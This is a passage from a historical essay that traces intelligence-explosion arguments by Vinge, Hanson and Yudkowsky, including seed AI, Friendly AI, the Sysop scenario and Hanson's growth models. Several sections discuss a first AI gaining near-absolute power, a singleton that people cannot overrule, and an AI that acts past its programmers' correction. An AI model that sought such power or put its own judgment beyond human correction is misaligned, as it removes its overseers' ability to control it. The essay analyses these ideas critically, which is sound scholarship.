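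Vinge's suggested projects were mostly modest. Chess tournaments could admit teams of people and programs, which might help research on intelligence amplification as much as admitting computers had helped AI. Decision software could take guidance from its user as well as give it. Local networks could make a group of colleagues more effective than its individual members, and researchers could treat such a group as a "combination organism". More ambitiously, he discussed connecting computers directly to the brain. Even 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus, and a link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second.

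Vinge thought that the Internet was moving fastest of all and might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". He believed that the computer systems of the time would already have collapsed under their own complexity if people had not helped one another on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. On this path, millions of better-connected people gradually get better at thinking together, and there is no first ultraintelligent machine.

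Vinge did not explain how a network of this kind would improve itself at a runaway pace. His argument for speed relies on simulations running faster than a brain can, but as long as people do some essential part of the network's thinking, their speed limits each cycle. If machines take over that part, this route becomes much more like the first one. The essay gives a good reason to think that amplification could produce superhuman groups, but only a weak reason to expect an intelligence explosion to follow.

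Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer, but he admitted he could not show that it was. One of his readers pointed out that improving individual people would create "a rather sinister elite". People have also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an improved human.

It is hard to tell whether the strongest minds in Vinge's essay are one mind or many. Vinge thought that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a mind composed of many smaller agents, with some very competent parts. Such minds would exchange thoughts over connections far faster than speech. People could copy and merge "pieces of ego", and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He suggested that the speed of a connection might decide where one self ends and another begins. This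 fits well with Solomonoff's idea of two experts in one head, though Vinge does not cite him.

If that is right, there may be no definite technical answer to whether one machine or many will cause the explosion, but the question of who keeps the gains would remain.

### What the critics said in 1998

Five years later Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and thirteen did. Good was invited but did not contribute, and neither did the economists Brad De Long and Hal Varian, so Hanson provided most of the economics. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted eight of the comments under the same title.

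Hanson wrote that some people pictured a single engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. They assumed that the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves, which implies that its intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. Hanson objected that if the engineer makes the easiest improvements first, later ones will be harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Computers had made chip engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of component density on a chip, because the design work had become harder too.

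These examples show that improvement need not run away. They are weaker evidence that it won't, since neither students nor chip engineers could change how their own brains work. Hanson was careful to attribute the picture to "some people". In Vinge's essay, superhuman minds create further minds, as Good's machines did, rather than redesigning themselves.

Hanson also argued that thinking faster or better makes certain kinds of production cheaper, which raises world output once but does not necessarily make it grow faster from then on. He rejected the idea that progress would stop without superhuman minds. Individual people can cope with only so much complexity, but groups already understand things that none of their members do and run systems too complicated for any one person. Hanson had the better argument on this point, and Vinge's own praise of Usenet supports it.

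Max More, a philosopher who promoted using technology to improve human beings, argued that the number of superintelligences matters as much as how intelligent they are. He thought that one or even a few would not speed up the economy much, because they would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms. Millions working together would bring rapid improvement, though he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". More's argument is strong for anything that involves building or testing in the physical world, but weaker for software, where a few very able minds could do a lot before needing help. Once a superintelligent program works, people can also quickly make millions of copies of it.

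Sandberg asked how small a group could be and still keep developing technology indefinitely. New projects need specialists from more and more fields, so a small group has to grow to hire them. He guessed that the minimum was somewhere between the population of a small country and the whole world economy. Solomonoff had already described a way around this, which was to copy trained machines. If one machine can be copied ten thousand times at little cost beyond the hardware, a single laboratory might have as many experts as a small country, though it would still have to buy its chips from others.

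Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, noted that Vinge had conceded that the self-aware parts of future systems might not be much larger than human minds. Vinge explained in his replies that the agent at the top of such a system might seem hardly deeper than a person, while the organisation it coordinated was far more creative. He also attached a 1996 essay about a future with billions of connected reasoning systems, many of them superhuman. They would compete somewhat like companies, with the losers' knowledge passing to the winners.

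In mid-September 1998 Vinge ranked the possibilities. The first was a very fast takeoff spread across many small connected systems. The second was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage such complex software. Amplified humans tied for third with a gradual merging of people and machines into a worldwide superorganism. He did not list a single runaway computer. His top-ranked scenario was both fast and distributed, whereas many later writers treated a fast takeoff and a local one as almost the same thing.

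Hanson eventually gave up trying to define the concept precisely and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little harsh, but it explains how people with quite different pictures of the future could all adopt the word "singularity".

Vinge's essay also became a convenient source for quoting Good. Hanson's comment opens with Good's words on the intelligence explosion, together with a forecast from the end of Good's paper. Vinge had paired the same two passages, so Hanson may well have taken both from him. Hanson's shorter version leaves out Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to control it.

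Vinge also gave a shorter version of his argument that left out networks, interfaces and biology, three of his four routes. A page from Elon University preserves this statement, which he gave to *Wired* in 1995. It says that once people make machines as smart as humans, it is only a small leap to imagine that they will soon make, "or cause to be made", machines smarter than any human. The physicist Michael Nielsen began his 1998 comment with this version and went on to discuss a "Dominant AI" that seizes control of every area where people care about being in charge.

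## The Singularity Institute and the AI that rewrites itself, 1996 to 2006

Yudkowsky's 1996 argument was about a community of researchers, human at first and later machine, who design faster computers and then think faster because they run on them. It did not include the idea he became known for, an AI that rewrites its own program.

### Two subjective years

The argument came out of a discussion on the Extropians' mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits with technology. Members were already discussing a single self-improving mind. Hanson (1996) quoted Dan Clemmensen that September in *Re: Darwinian Extropy*. Clemmensen expected a superintelligence with a computer component to design better hardware and software for itself, which he thought would probably lead to "a rapid feedback process".

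In November, Hanson (1996) objected in *Re: Zones of Thought* that the difficulty of getting smarter might rise so quickly that even smarter minds would take longer to make each improvement. He thought people knew far too little to rule this out. Hal Finney (1996) agreed in the same thread and compared minds to the different sizes of infinity in mathematics, where no general rule leads from one size to the next. He suggested that superintelligent minds might likewise reach a plateau and stay there until somebody made a fundamental breakthrough.

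Three days later, Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that faster computers alone would be enough. Computing power doubles every two years, and he argued that once computers do the research, it will double every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. A mind running at double speed does two years of thinking in one calendar year.

The first doubling after machines match human researchers therefore takes two years, the second one year and the third six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, computing power reaches infinity four years after machines match the researchers. Chalmers's example follows the same series, but in Yudkowsky's example only speed increases. By the twentieth doubling, the researchers would have two minutes to design and manufacture a new generation of chips.

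Yudkowsky thought this "recursive Moore's Law" would outrun any task, however steeply its difficulty rose. That would be true if computing power really became unlimited. But Hanson's doubt applies to improving chips as much as to improving minds, and the four-year total depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work. If the work grows, the result can be very different:

| Work needed for each doubling | Researchers' own years | Calendar years | Result |
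|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | 2, 1, ½, ¼ … | Infinity after 4 years |
| Grows by half each time | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | Infinity after 8 years |
| Doubles each time | 2, 4, 8, 16 … | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Ordinary exponential growth |
| Triples each time | 2, 6, 18, 54 … | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | Growth slows down |

Yudkowsky had assumed the first row. Hanson (1996) replied briefly the next day, under the same subject line, that computer power is not the same as smartness and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument to show that it doubles every two subjective years.

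William Kitchen (1996) thought the first objection missed the point, because the scenario begins with computers that are already about as intelligent as people and from then on needs only speed. He agreed with the second objection, because the two-year doubling had never depended on human minds alone. Chip designers already used simulators, layout software and automatic checks, all of which ran better on each new generation of computers, and the number of designers had grown. Kitchen expected machine researchers to produce a doubling time that was perhaps shorter but still constant.

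This was the best reply on the list, and Hanson made much the same argument in 1998. It implies that each doubling had taken more work than the one before, which puts the historical record closer to the third row of the table than to the first. But the argument isn't conclusive, because people still did part of the work at human speed. That part may have held back the rest, and machines that did all of the work would remove this limit.

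Two other replies weakened the argument less. Michael Lorrey (1996) corrected the doubling time to 18 months at equal cost, which only shortens the time to infinity to three years. Eugene Leitl (1996) thought that hardware progress was already levelling off, but it did not level off for decades. He also complained that a mathematical singularity is not the technological one, which he called "just a mental, fuzzy picture" of a future too different to predict.

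Yudkowsky told the story at greater length in his essay *Staring into the Singularity*. In the passages that Hanson quoted from it in 1998, computers match human minds in around 2035 if progress continues at the old rate. The intelligence on the planet is then the number of humans plus the number of such computers, and "a group of human-equivalent computers" does the research. None of these computers rewrites its own program, and they could work for many rival firms. This is much closer to Solomonoff's community of machine researchers than to one runaway machine.

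Damien Sullivan (1998), in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, repeated Kitchen's point that each chip already helps people design the next. Sullivan could see why this feedback loop would give exponential growth, but not why the growth would become explosive.

Yudkowsky had never relied on the argument as a forecast. In a message quoted that December by a list member calling himself Twirlip of Greymist (1996), he called it an "attention-catcher" and "memetic engineering", or wording an idea so that it spreads. Twirlip answered that the readers most worth winning over were also the most likely to spot the flaw. By September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) had conceded that the scenario "does not describe a plausible situation", since nothing justified extending the doubling time forever. He still defended it as a "least-case argument" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing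 and any gain in intelligence.

Hanson (1998) replied that the scenario might be far too optimistic in other ways, so Yudkowsky had to answer the criticisms before anyone could accept it as a lower bound. Hanson was right, because a lower bound cannot include optimistic assumptions. The scenario is cautious in leaving out nanotechnology, but it also makes the optimistic assumption that each doubling takes a constant amount of work.

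### A program that works on its own code

Yudkowsky's more serious case was about software. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he responded to the critics whom Hanson had invited to discuss Vinge's idea, especially Max More, who was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI but doubted that it would jump straight to superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered by analyzing what he called a "seed AI".

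Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term as his own in a message the following year, *Re: AI*. He defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its architecture, the overall plan of how its parts work together. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, until it reaches the limits of its hardware or becomes able to develop nanotechnology.

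*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces the ambition to build a self-improving program back to the beginning of computer science. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1966 that programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement would start "a rapid evolutionary process". Yudkowsky's contribution was to propose building such a program first, and to try to work out when its improvements would keep going.

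The argument of 1996 had everyone who designs computers making the improvements, but by this point a single program was expected to improve itself. Each cycle of improvement was also much shorter, because a program that improves its own code does not have to wait for new chips.

Yudkowsky described the process with three quantities. Power (P) is the hardware the AI runs on, efficiency (E) is how much intelligence it gets out of that hardware, and intelligence (I) lets it find ways to be more efficient. He gave no formula, but the simplest one that fits is I = P × E. In the short run P is fixed. Suppose one extra unit of intelligence lets the AI raise its efficiency by s. That adds another P × s units of intelligence, and the step can then repeat.

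If P × s is ½, a first gain of 10 units leads to another 5, then 2½, and the total never exceeds 20. If P × s is 1 or more, the gains do not shrink. Yudkowsky called the start of this self-sustaining stage the "Transcend Point" and said that an AI was "bottlenecked" when extra intelligence hardly raised its efficiency. He thought the amount of hardware might matter as much as all the details of the design. The formula shows why, since doubling P can raise P × s from 0.6 to 1.2, enough to keep the gains from shrinking.

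An early seed AI could only tune what it already had. Making a routine faster would free some computing power for a wider search for other improvements. Yudkowsky expected much more from an AI that understood its architecture, because it could write new abilities. One of his examples was a sense for code. People can rotate a shape in their heads without calculating anything, because the visual cortex does it for them. A programmer with a similar sense for software would perceive a program's structure directly, and an AI that gave itself this sense would be better at writing its next improvement.

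Yudkowsky's later paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) helps explain why he emphasised architecture. It described a mind as a system of many specialised parts that depend on one another. Evolution builds such systems slowly because a new part spreads only if it is immediately useful. If five genes for the parts of an eye were each present in 20% of a population, independently of one another, only one animal in 3,125 would have a complete eye. A designer with foresight can add all five parts together. An AI that only tunes its routines one by one has much the same limitation as evolution, but one that understands its whole design can make several changes together that would be useless separately.

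In the same paper, Yudkowsky thought that an AI project would probably start with a primitive general intelligence. Human evolution, by contrast, produced very complex animals long before general intelligence appeared. Even a primitive intelligence would be a tool for building the rest of the AI. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky later founded, also describes a program that starts below human level and improves over many rounds.

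People would still have to do most of the work at the start. In a message titled *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making the AI self-improving, and 10% into making it safe for people.

### Where the improvement might stop

More raised a serious doubt about this account, and Yudkowsky wrote several times that More could be right. Since all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, that level might be a bottleneck for any mind. Yudkowsky answered that genes and the growth of the nervous system wire the human brain, and neither improves when a person gets smarter. The human level therefore shows where that process stopped, and is little evidence about a mind that can redesign itself.

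That is a good answer to More, but it also removes the best evidence for Yudkowsky's own view. If no human has ever rewritten a brain, people are no proof that rewriting a mind makes the next rewrite easier. His nearest example was Lenat's Eurisko, which could modify its own rules of thumb but had stalled. Yudkowsky blamed the stall on its inability to program new domains and took it as a sign that architecture would be the main obstacle. He also guessed that it would be the last obstacle, though he wrote that he attached "no great force" to that guess.

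Yudkowsky expected the AI to be stuck for a while somewhere below the human level, then to rise quickly past it. Clumsy early design could make the jump larger. If the first seed AI needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain just to work, then once it became as efficient as a brain, it would need only 1% of the hardware for its old intelligence and could use the other 99% for greater intelligence. But if people turned out to be the more efficient designers, an AI might run on little hardware and stay near the human level for years. He put the upper limit at ten years.

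Programmers would drop out of the process partly because they would be too slow. An AI that perceived code directly could write and debug it faster and better than its programmers, and waiting for them to approve each change would hold it back. But until the AI was intelligent enough to advance chip design or nanotechnology itself, its computing power would grow only as fast as the chip industry allowed, so it would still depend on the economy-wide process of 1996.

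In hindsight, the biggest difficulty with seed AI is the idea that a mind's intelligence is in its source code. Most of the ability of today's neural networks is in billions of numbers set by training. Such an AI can gain some speed by rewriting the program that runs it, but to become much more intelligent, it usually needs more training or has to help design and train a new model. Designing a new model is closer to what Good's machines do.

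### From an industry to one AI

Yudkowsky's plans for building a seed AI also narrowed, from a project that anyone could join to the work of one small organisation. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) originally proposed starting a whole AI industry. In May 2000, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky 2000) announced a guide to building a seed AI with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." After the Singularity Institute was founded that July, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan saying that the industry might be unnecessary and that the Institute did not intend to develop its AI as open-source software.

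*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the Institute's best-known early publication, is a nearly book-length account of how to give such an AI good goals. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for systems that benefit people and do not harm them, even after they become far more intelligent than their makers. The theory of AI in the work comes from a companion piece of the same year, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*.

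Yudkowsky explicitly predicted a single machine. His "default" scenario was "a singular 'seed' AI" that improves itself until it is superintelligent and then develops nanotechnology in the shortest time physically possible. He wrote that he chose this scenario because he thought it was the most likely and had the highest stakes. He inferred from it that the first self-modifying AI to surpass the human level would have, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world", as a direct consequence of how fast self-improvement could go.

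Rapid self-improvement gives the first AI absolute power only if the passage to superintelligence is short compared with the gap between projects. Suppose two projects are a month apart. If the passage takes a week, the first AI finishes three weeks before the second one begins. If it takes two years, the two improve side by side for 23 months, and neither has anything like absolute power. The conclusion also depends on the second project being unable to copy the first or buy what it sells.

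The argument also depends on nanotechnology, because a superintelligent program without machinery has to persuade or pay people to act for it. Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that he was no authority on nanotechnology and that Drexler had assured him such fast construction was possible. If Drexler was wrong about the speed, even an extremely intelligent first AI might have to deal with factories, suppliers and governments for years.

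A few pages earlier in the same book, Yudkowsky lists "Monolithic, singleton AI" among the assumptions that are *not* conservative for designing a Friendly AI. This seems to contradict the later passage because he was doing two different jobs, forecasting and safety design. A toll bridge's financial planner cautiously assumes half as many drivers as expected, while its engineer cautiously assumes ten times as many, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Similarly, a forecaster might cautiously assume slow progress, but a safety designer should prepare for an AI that becomes superintelligent within weeks or hours and has its own nanotechnology.

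On this reasoning, the designer should also prepare for many AIs with different goals, which might form their own society or even evolve. Yudkowsky thought it unsafe to assume that a majority of the AIs would have to agree before anything terrible could happen, because one bad AI among millions might be enough to do severe damage. If each of a million AIs independently had a one-in-a-million chance of turning out badly, the chance that at least one did would be 63%.

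Yudkowsky predicted one AI but warned designers not to rely on there being only one. The difference matters because a single AI was the easier case for safety. He wrote that evolving a diverse population of AIs would make Friendliness "substantially more difficult". On the speed of takeoff, his prediction and his cautious assumption were the same.

### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

The next problem was what a Friendly AI should do with so much power. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* had described the project's purpose as creating a "Transition Guide", an AI that would safely develop nanotechnology and later technologies and guide humanity through the change. The role was temporary, but it could lead to a more permanent arrangement that Yudkowsky called the Sysop Scenario, after the system operators who run computer networks.

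A Sysop would be a superintelligence acting as the operating system for all the matter in the part of space where people live. Yudkowsky placed it somewhere between a friendly genie and a law of physics. People could do as they liked, except that nobody could kill, injure or alter another person without that person's permission. The Sysop would not carry out such an action, just as a computer prevents one program from overwriting another's memory.

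Some people objected that no truly Friendly AI would seize power of this kind, even temporarily. Yudkowsky replied that they were confusing physical power with a dictator's power over society. He argued that humans have evolved a tendency to abuse power, so they sensibly consider it wrong to gather too much of it, but that an AI without that tendency could have unlimited power and never use it in a way anyone minded. He called the scenario a side issue, but useful as an extreme test because it showed how good the AI's goals would need to be.

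His reply addresses the fear that a ruler may want to abuse its position, but it does less to address honest mistakes. People would have no way to overrule a Sysop that misunderstood what counts as harm or consent, and Yudkowsky marked several places in his favourite fictional example, Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where "consent" and "intervention" would need a definition. The Sysop would also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. By this stage Yudkowsky had answered yes to all four questions about "one machine": one AI is first, rewrites itself, keeps the gains and could end up in control.

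### Getting it right the first time

A single first AI with such power leaves no room for a second attempt. Yudkowsky wanted designers to assume that nobody could pull the plug if the first version went wrong, though cautious forecasters might assume that somebody could. His rule was "Get it right the first time", by which he meant zero *nonrecoverable* errors in the first version to pass the human level.

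The rule permits ordinary errors, so it is less absurd than it sounds. Yudkowsky thought programmers were nearly certain to make some, including philosophical ones about what is good. He separated the content of an AI's morality, meaning its particular decisions, from its ability to learn morality and from the structure that makes it *want* to learn. An AI can recover from a mistake in the content if it wants to find and correct the mistake, but it might not recover from one in the structure, because an AI that does not care what its makers meant has no reason to accept a correction.

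The makers can also correct the AI only for so long. Yudkowsky used the term "Bayesian Boundary" for the point where the AI understands people so well that it can predict everything its programmers might tell it, so their instructions add no information. He hoped that a Friendly AI would then act on what they would have said for good reasons, without waiting for them to say it. This second way in which people leave the process is more worrying than the first, because an AI that rewrites its code without help might still take orders about what to aim for. Beyond the boundary, the outcome depends on whether the AI already cares about the right things.

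Yudkowsky applied the same caution in retrospect, writing that when Lenat first switched on Eurisko, the only safeguard was that a runaway happened to be impossible. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, where scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, even though they allegedly put the chance at three in a million. As far as he knew, nobody had regarded Eurisko as a risk. The comparison is fair as a criticism of the lack of any check, but it does not show that the two risks were similar. Nobody had equations for a runaway in Eurisko like those the physicists had for their chain reaction.

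The book does allow for other projects. Yudkowsky recommended lighter safety measures for companies, advising them to build each structural feature one step before their AI needed it. He also hoped that the Institute could one day employ a "Friendship Evangelist" to help other groups, under confidentiality agreements if necessary. This makes sense only if one of those groups might succeed first. If there are many capable projects, every one of them has to get it right the first time, and even if the Institute did, it would still have to hope that the others did too.

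### The 2006 chapter and Good

Yudkowsky later called everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete, so the Sysop does not represent his settled view. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* brought his argument to a wider academic audience. He wrote it for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 Oxford University Press book that Bostrom co-edited, and sent a draft to several mailing lists in June 2006 (Yudkowsky 2006, *Two draft papers*).

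In a version of his chapter from the end of August, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the technical literature contained virtually no discussion of the subject. Good had hoped for a thorough discussion by 1980. Much of the chapter concerns mistakes in how people imagine AI. Yudkowsky argued that they think of intelligence as the difference between a dull person and Einstein, when that whole range is a small dot on the scale from an amoeba to a human. If he is right about the scale, an AI that improves at a steady pace could quickly go from well below people to well above them, even without an intelligence explosion.

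He also described how things could go wrong without anyone intending harm. Researchers might assemble algorithms that work without understanding why, and believe without good reason that the result will be friendly. He thought people could survive not knowing how to build a friendly AI as long as they recognized that they did not know how.

In the chapter, Yudkowsky explained how intelligence could rise suddenly through recursive self-improvement, citing Good's 1965 paper. An AI gets better at writing the internal functions of an AI, so it rewrites its own and becomes even better at rewriting them. He contrasted this with people, who learn and build on earlier discoveries but have never rewritten their brains, which he noted are much the same as they were ten thousand years ago.

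Good's paper supports part of this. In both his machines and Yudkowsky's AI, whatever makes the improvements gets better at making them, which is the feature that matters most for an intelligence explosion. But none of Good's machines rewrites how it thinks. They mainly design successors, and the one that improves itself does so gradually, by adding equipment.

A reader who knows Good only through this reference would therefore credit him with a mechanism that Yudkowsky developed. The substitution is easy to miss because both mechanisms can produce an intelligence explosion, and a series of successor machines could improve as fast as a program that rewrites itself if each machine took only a few hours to build. The mechanisms differ in what happens to the gains. A successor may have another owner and other aims, while a program that rewrites itself keeps what it gains, at least as long as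 nobody else gets a copy.

Yudkowsky cared most about the machine's goals. He argued that a mind able to modify itself precisely would tend to preserve its original goals, since changing them would usually be a bad idea by its current standards. The goals of the first mind intelligent enough to improve itself might then determine the whole future. Good had also made the outcome depend on the first machine, but he required only that it be docile enough to tell people how to control it. This assumes that people would still be able to use the advice.

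In 2013, Yudkowsky explained that he had written in the singular mostly because he expected large returns on reinvestment. That explanation fits this chapter better than it fits *Creating Friendly AI*, in which he forecast a single AI.

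## Hanson's models of a faster-growing economy, 1998 to 2000

In September 1998, while the Extropians were arguing about Vinge, Hanson asked Yudkowsky which earlier kinds of growth might be a guide to an intelligence explosion. His examples included the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities and the progress of AI research. Yudkowsky answered "None, of course", because he had a theory of how to build an AI and saw no need for analogies. He did not "know or care about" very rapid world economic growth. He expected something more concrete, a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power.

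Hanson replied that computers were already that much faster than people at arithmetic, so it was unclear what a multiple of human power meant. He thought it was most natural to measure intelligence by the income a thinker could earn by solving real problems, and to use growth rates to say when something would happen. Measuring intelligence by income favoured a future in which machines sell their work, because income is a poor measure of a machine that takes resources instead of buying them.

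Twelve days later, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, Hanson (1998) told the list that he had "finally" done a formal analysis of what would happen to growth, wages and population if machines could do people's jobs. He did not assume that any machine was smarter than a person.

### Human workers and machine workers

The analysis starts from a textbook growth model, to which Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, added computers and as little else as he could. Output depends on four things:

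Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

- Y is the economy's output per year.
- A is the general level of technology.
- L is labour.
- M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education.
- α, β and γ measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, then 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%.

Because the inputs multiply one another, more of any one makes the others more productive. An office with better computers gets more work from each clerk, and in a competitive market the clerk's wage rises. The exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input yields less than twice the output. Hanson chose such exponents to keep growth from accelerating without limit.

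Machines that can do a person's job count as labour, so total labour is L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is machine labour. Because the two are added instead of multiplied, a machine worker replaces a human one. Computers therefore raise wages while they are only tools, but can lower them once they can do people's jobs.

An investor will build a machine worker only if it earns at least what it costs to use. A year's use of a computer costs the interest on its price plus the value it loses as newer ones get cheaper. If interest is 5% and computer prices halve every two years, the yearly cost is about 40% of the price, so a $100,000 machine has to earn roughly $40,000 a year. While machines cost more to use than people, U is zero and wages rise with output per person. Once machines cost less, investors keep adding them until the wage equals the cost of using one. After that, wages fall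 as fast as computer prices.

### From 4.3% a year to 45%

Let g be the growth rate of output, a the growth rate of technology, h the growth rate of the human population and p the rate at which computers get cheaper. Without machine workers, steady growth is:

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

With machine workers, it is:

g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Human population growth no longer appears in the numerator, where labour's exponent α now multiplies the fall in computer prices. The denominator is smaller because the economy can buy labour, as well as factories, with its own output, so extra output pays for more of nearly every input to production.

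Hanson's example has α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 34.7%. Growth without machine workers is then (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) / 0.48, or 4.3% a year. With them it is (1 + 9.36) / 0.23, or 45% a year. (This is a continuous rate, so over a full year output rises by 57%.)

| | Before machine workers | After |
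|---|---|---|
| Output | Doubles every 16 years | Doubles every 18 months |
| Wages | Double every 25 years | Halve every two years |
| Workers, human and machine | Double every 46 years | Double every 10 months |

Almost all of the speed-up comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling when machine workers became worth building, growth would be 4.3% (1 / 0.23), the same as before. If prices halved every four years, growth would be about 25%. Hanson assumed the fall in prices, and the machine workers in his model don't cause it.

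The result also depends on the exponents. If customers still want people for certain jobs, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months instead of 18. Raising all three exponents by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. Yudkowsky later described this economy as doubling within months, which fits that last variant better than the main example.

Falling wages need not make people poor, because if they own a constant share of all capital, their income grows about as fast as the economy. But anyone who lives only on wages would soon be in trouble, since after ten years the wage would be about 3% of its original level. When Mike Lorrey complained on the list that the paper implied poverty for all, Hanson answered that humans might get all the consumption or no more per head than the machines. The most important question for most people would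 be which of these would happen, and the equations don't determine that.

In the simple model, machines go from doing no human jobs to being able to do any of them. Hanson's second model ranks all jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers, and computers take over the jobs with the smallest advantage first. In his example, people's advantage is three times as large in the job three-quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job a quarter of the way up. Machines could then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years if output per person grew by 22% a year. That growth rate seems to assume part of the boom the example is meant to illustrate, but it makes little difference, since the same change would take about six years at the old rate of 2.8%.

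### The replies in October

Yudkowsky replied the next day. He set aside his own objections and recommended Mark Gubrud's essay on nanotechnology and international security, in which Gubrud argues that fully automated arms production would tempt rivals to strike first. Yudkowsky called Hanson's scenario a "Weak Singularity" and thought it improbable. If it did happen, he expected a significant fraction of mankind to die violently, partly because people freed from work would turn to wars of conquest, as he thought the idle had done in the Middle Ages.

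Hanson asked how Gubrud's prediction of wars was an objection, since he was predicting growth rates, wages and population, and both could be right. He also doubted the premise, because technology was changing much faster than a thousand years earlier and it was not clear that wars had got worse. He told another list member, Joe Jenkins, that his first step was to find out what would happen without political intervention, and that people could then discuss which interventions were likely or desirable. Hanson was right that the threat of war does not change his equations, but it counts against using them as a forecast, because investors who expect a war may not build factories at the rate that 45% growth requires.

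The more useful criticism came from Doug Bailey, who asked why Hanson had used "exogenous" growth, in which technology improves at a rate fixed from outside the model. In "endogenous" models, economic activity itself improves technology, and Bailey thought this was a better match for an economy with advanced AI. Hanson agreed that such models would be interesting, but they make large changes in growth easier to produce, and economists agreed less about how to build them. He had avoided them so that nobody could accuse him of having "cooked" the speed-up.

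In one variant of Hanson's model, general technology and computer prices both improve with production experience. He set it up to give the familiar doubling time of 16 years. When he lowered human labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, as if machines had taken over less than 4% of what people do, the doubling time fell to 13 months. With fixed technical progress, the same change lowers it only to 14 years. At 0.24 there is no steady growth, and the economy accelerates without end. Hanson had good reason to worry about this variant and to keep it out of his main case, because a model so sensitive to a change of 0.001 is a poor basis for a forecast.

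Hanson described the main case as an attempt at "more of a lower bound on growth rates". Some of its assumptions are cautious: technical progress never speeds up, and returns diminish. But he also assumed that factories can produce machine workers instantly, that no capital wears out, and that computer prices keep halving every two years however large the machine population gets. The objection he had made to Yudkowsky's "least-case argument" in September therefore applies to his own model too.

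### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson's second line of work that year relied on history rather than a proposed mechanism. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) announced in June that the economy seemed to have grown in a sequence of modes, each with its own steady doubling time. He revised the paper at least three times in 2000. He introduced the March version with the subject line *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* because he now "basically" predicted a singularity within a century.

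*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, May 2000 version) uses 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. For nearly all of that time people lived close to subsistence, so De Long could estimate output from population. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two newer population estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC.

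Hanson treated each mode as a part of the economy that grows exponentially from the start and is at first too small to notice. He combined an older part x with a newer part y using the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, the parts add. A larger a makes the change from one mode to the next more sudden, and an a near zero makes it very slow. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which grew alongside farming and helped it.

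| Mode | Doubling time | Largest from | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 145 times |

The last row gives a doubling time of 6.3 years, although world output was doubling about every 15 years in 2000. Hal Finney at first took the row's date, 2019 in the March version, for a typo. In Hanson's fit, the industrial part had been growing at the faster rate all along, but the slow transition kept total output growing more slowly. Hanson pointed to scientific journals as a possible sign of what the new part was. Their number had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double.

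On this account, growth should have kept rising. For 2026 the fitted equation gives growth of about 5.7% a year, a doubling time of about 12 years, but the International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1%. The economist David Roodman notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a slower pace than in Hanson's day. The economy has therefore moved away from the 6.3-year doubling time on which the rest of Hanson's forecast depends.

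### Two weeks or four years

To estimate the next mode's doubling time, Hanson assumed that the next jump would be about as large as one of the earlier three. Dividing 6.3 years by each gives 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". If such a mode first became noticeable in 2041, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

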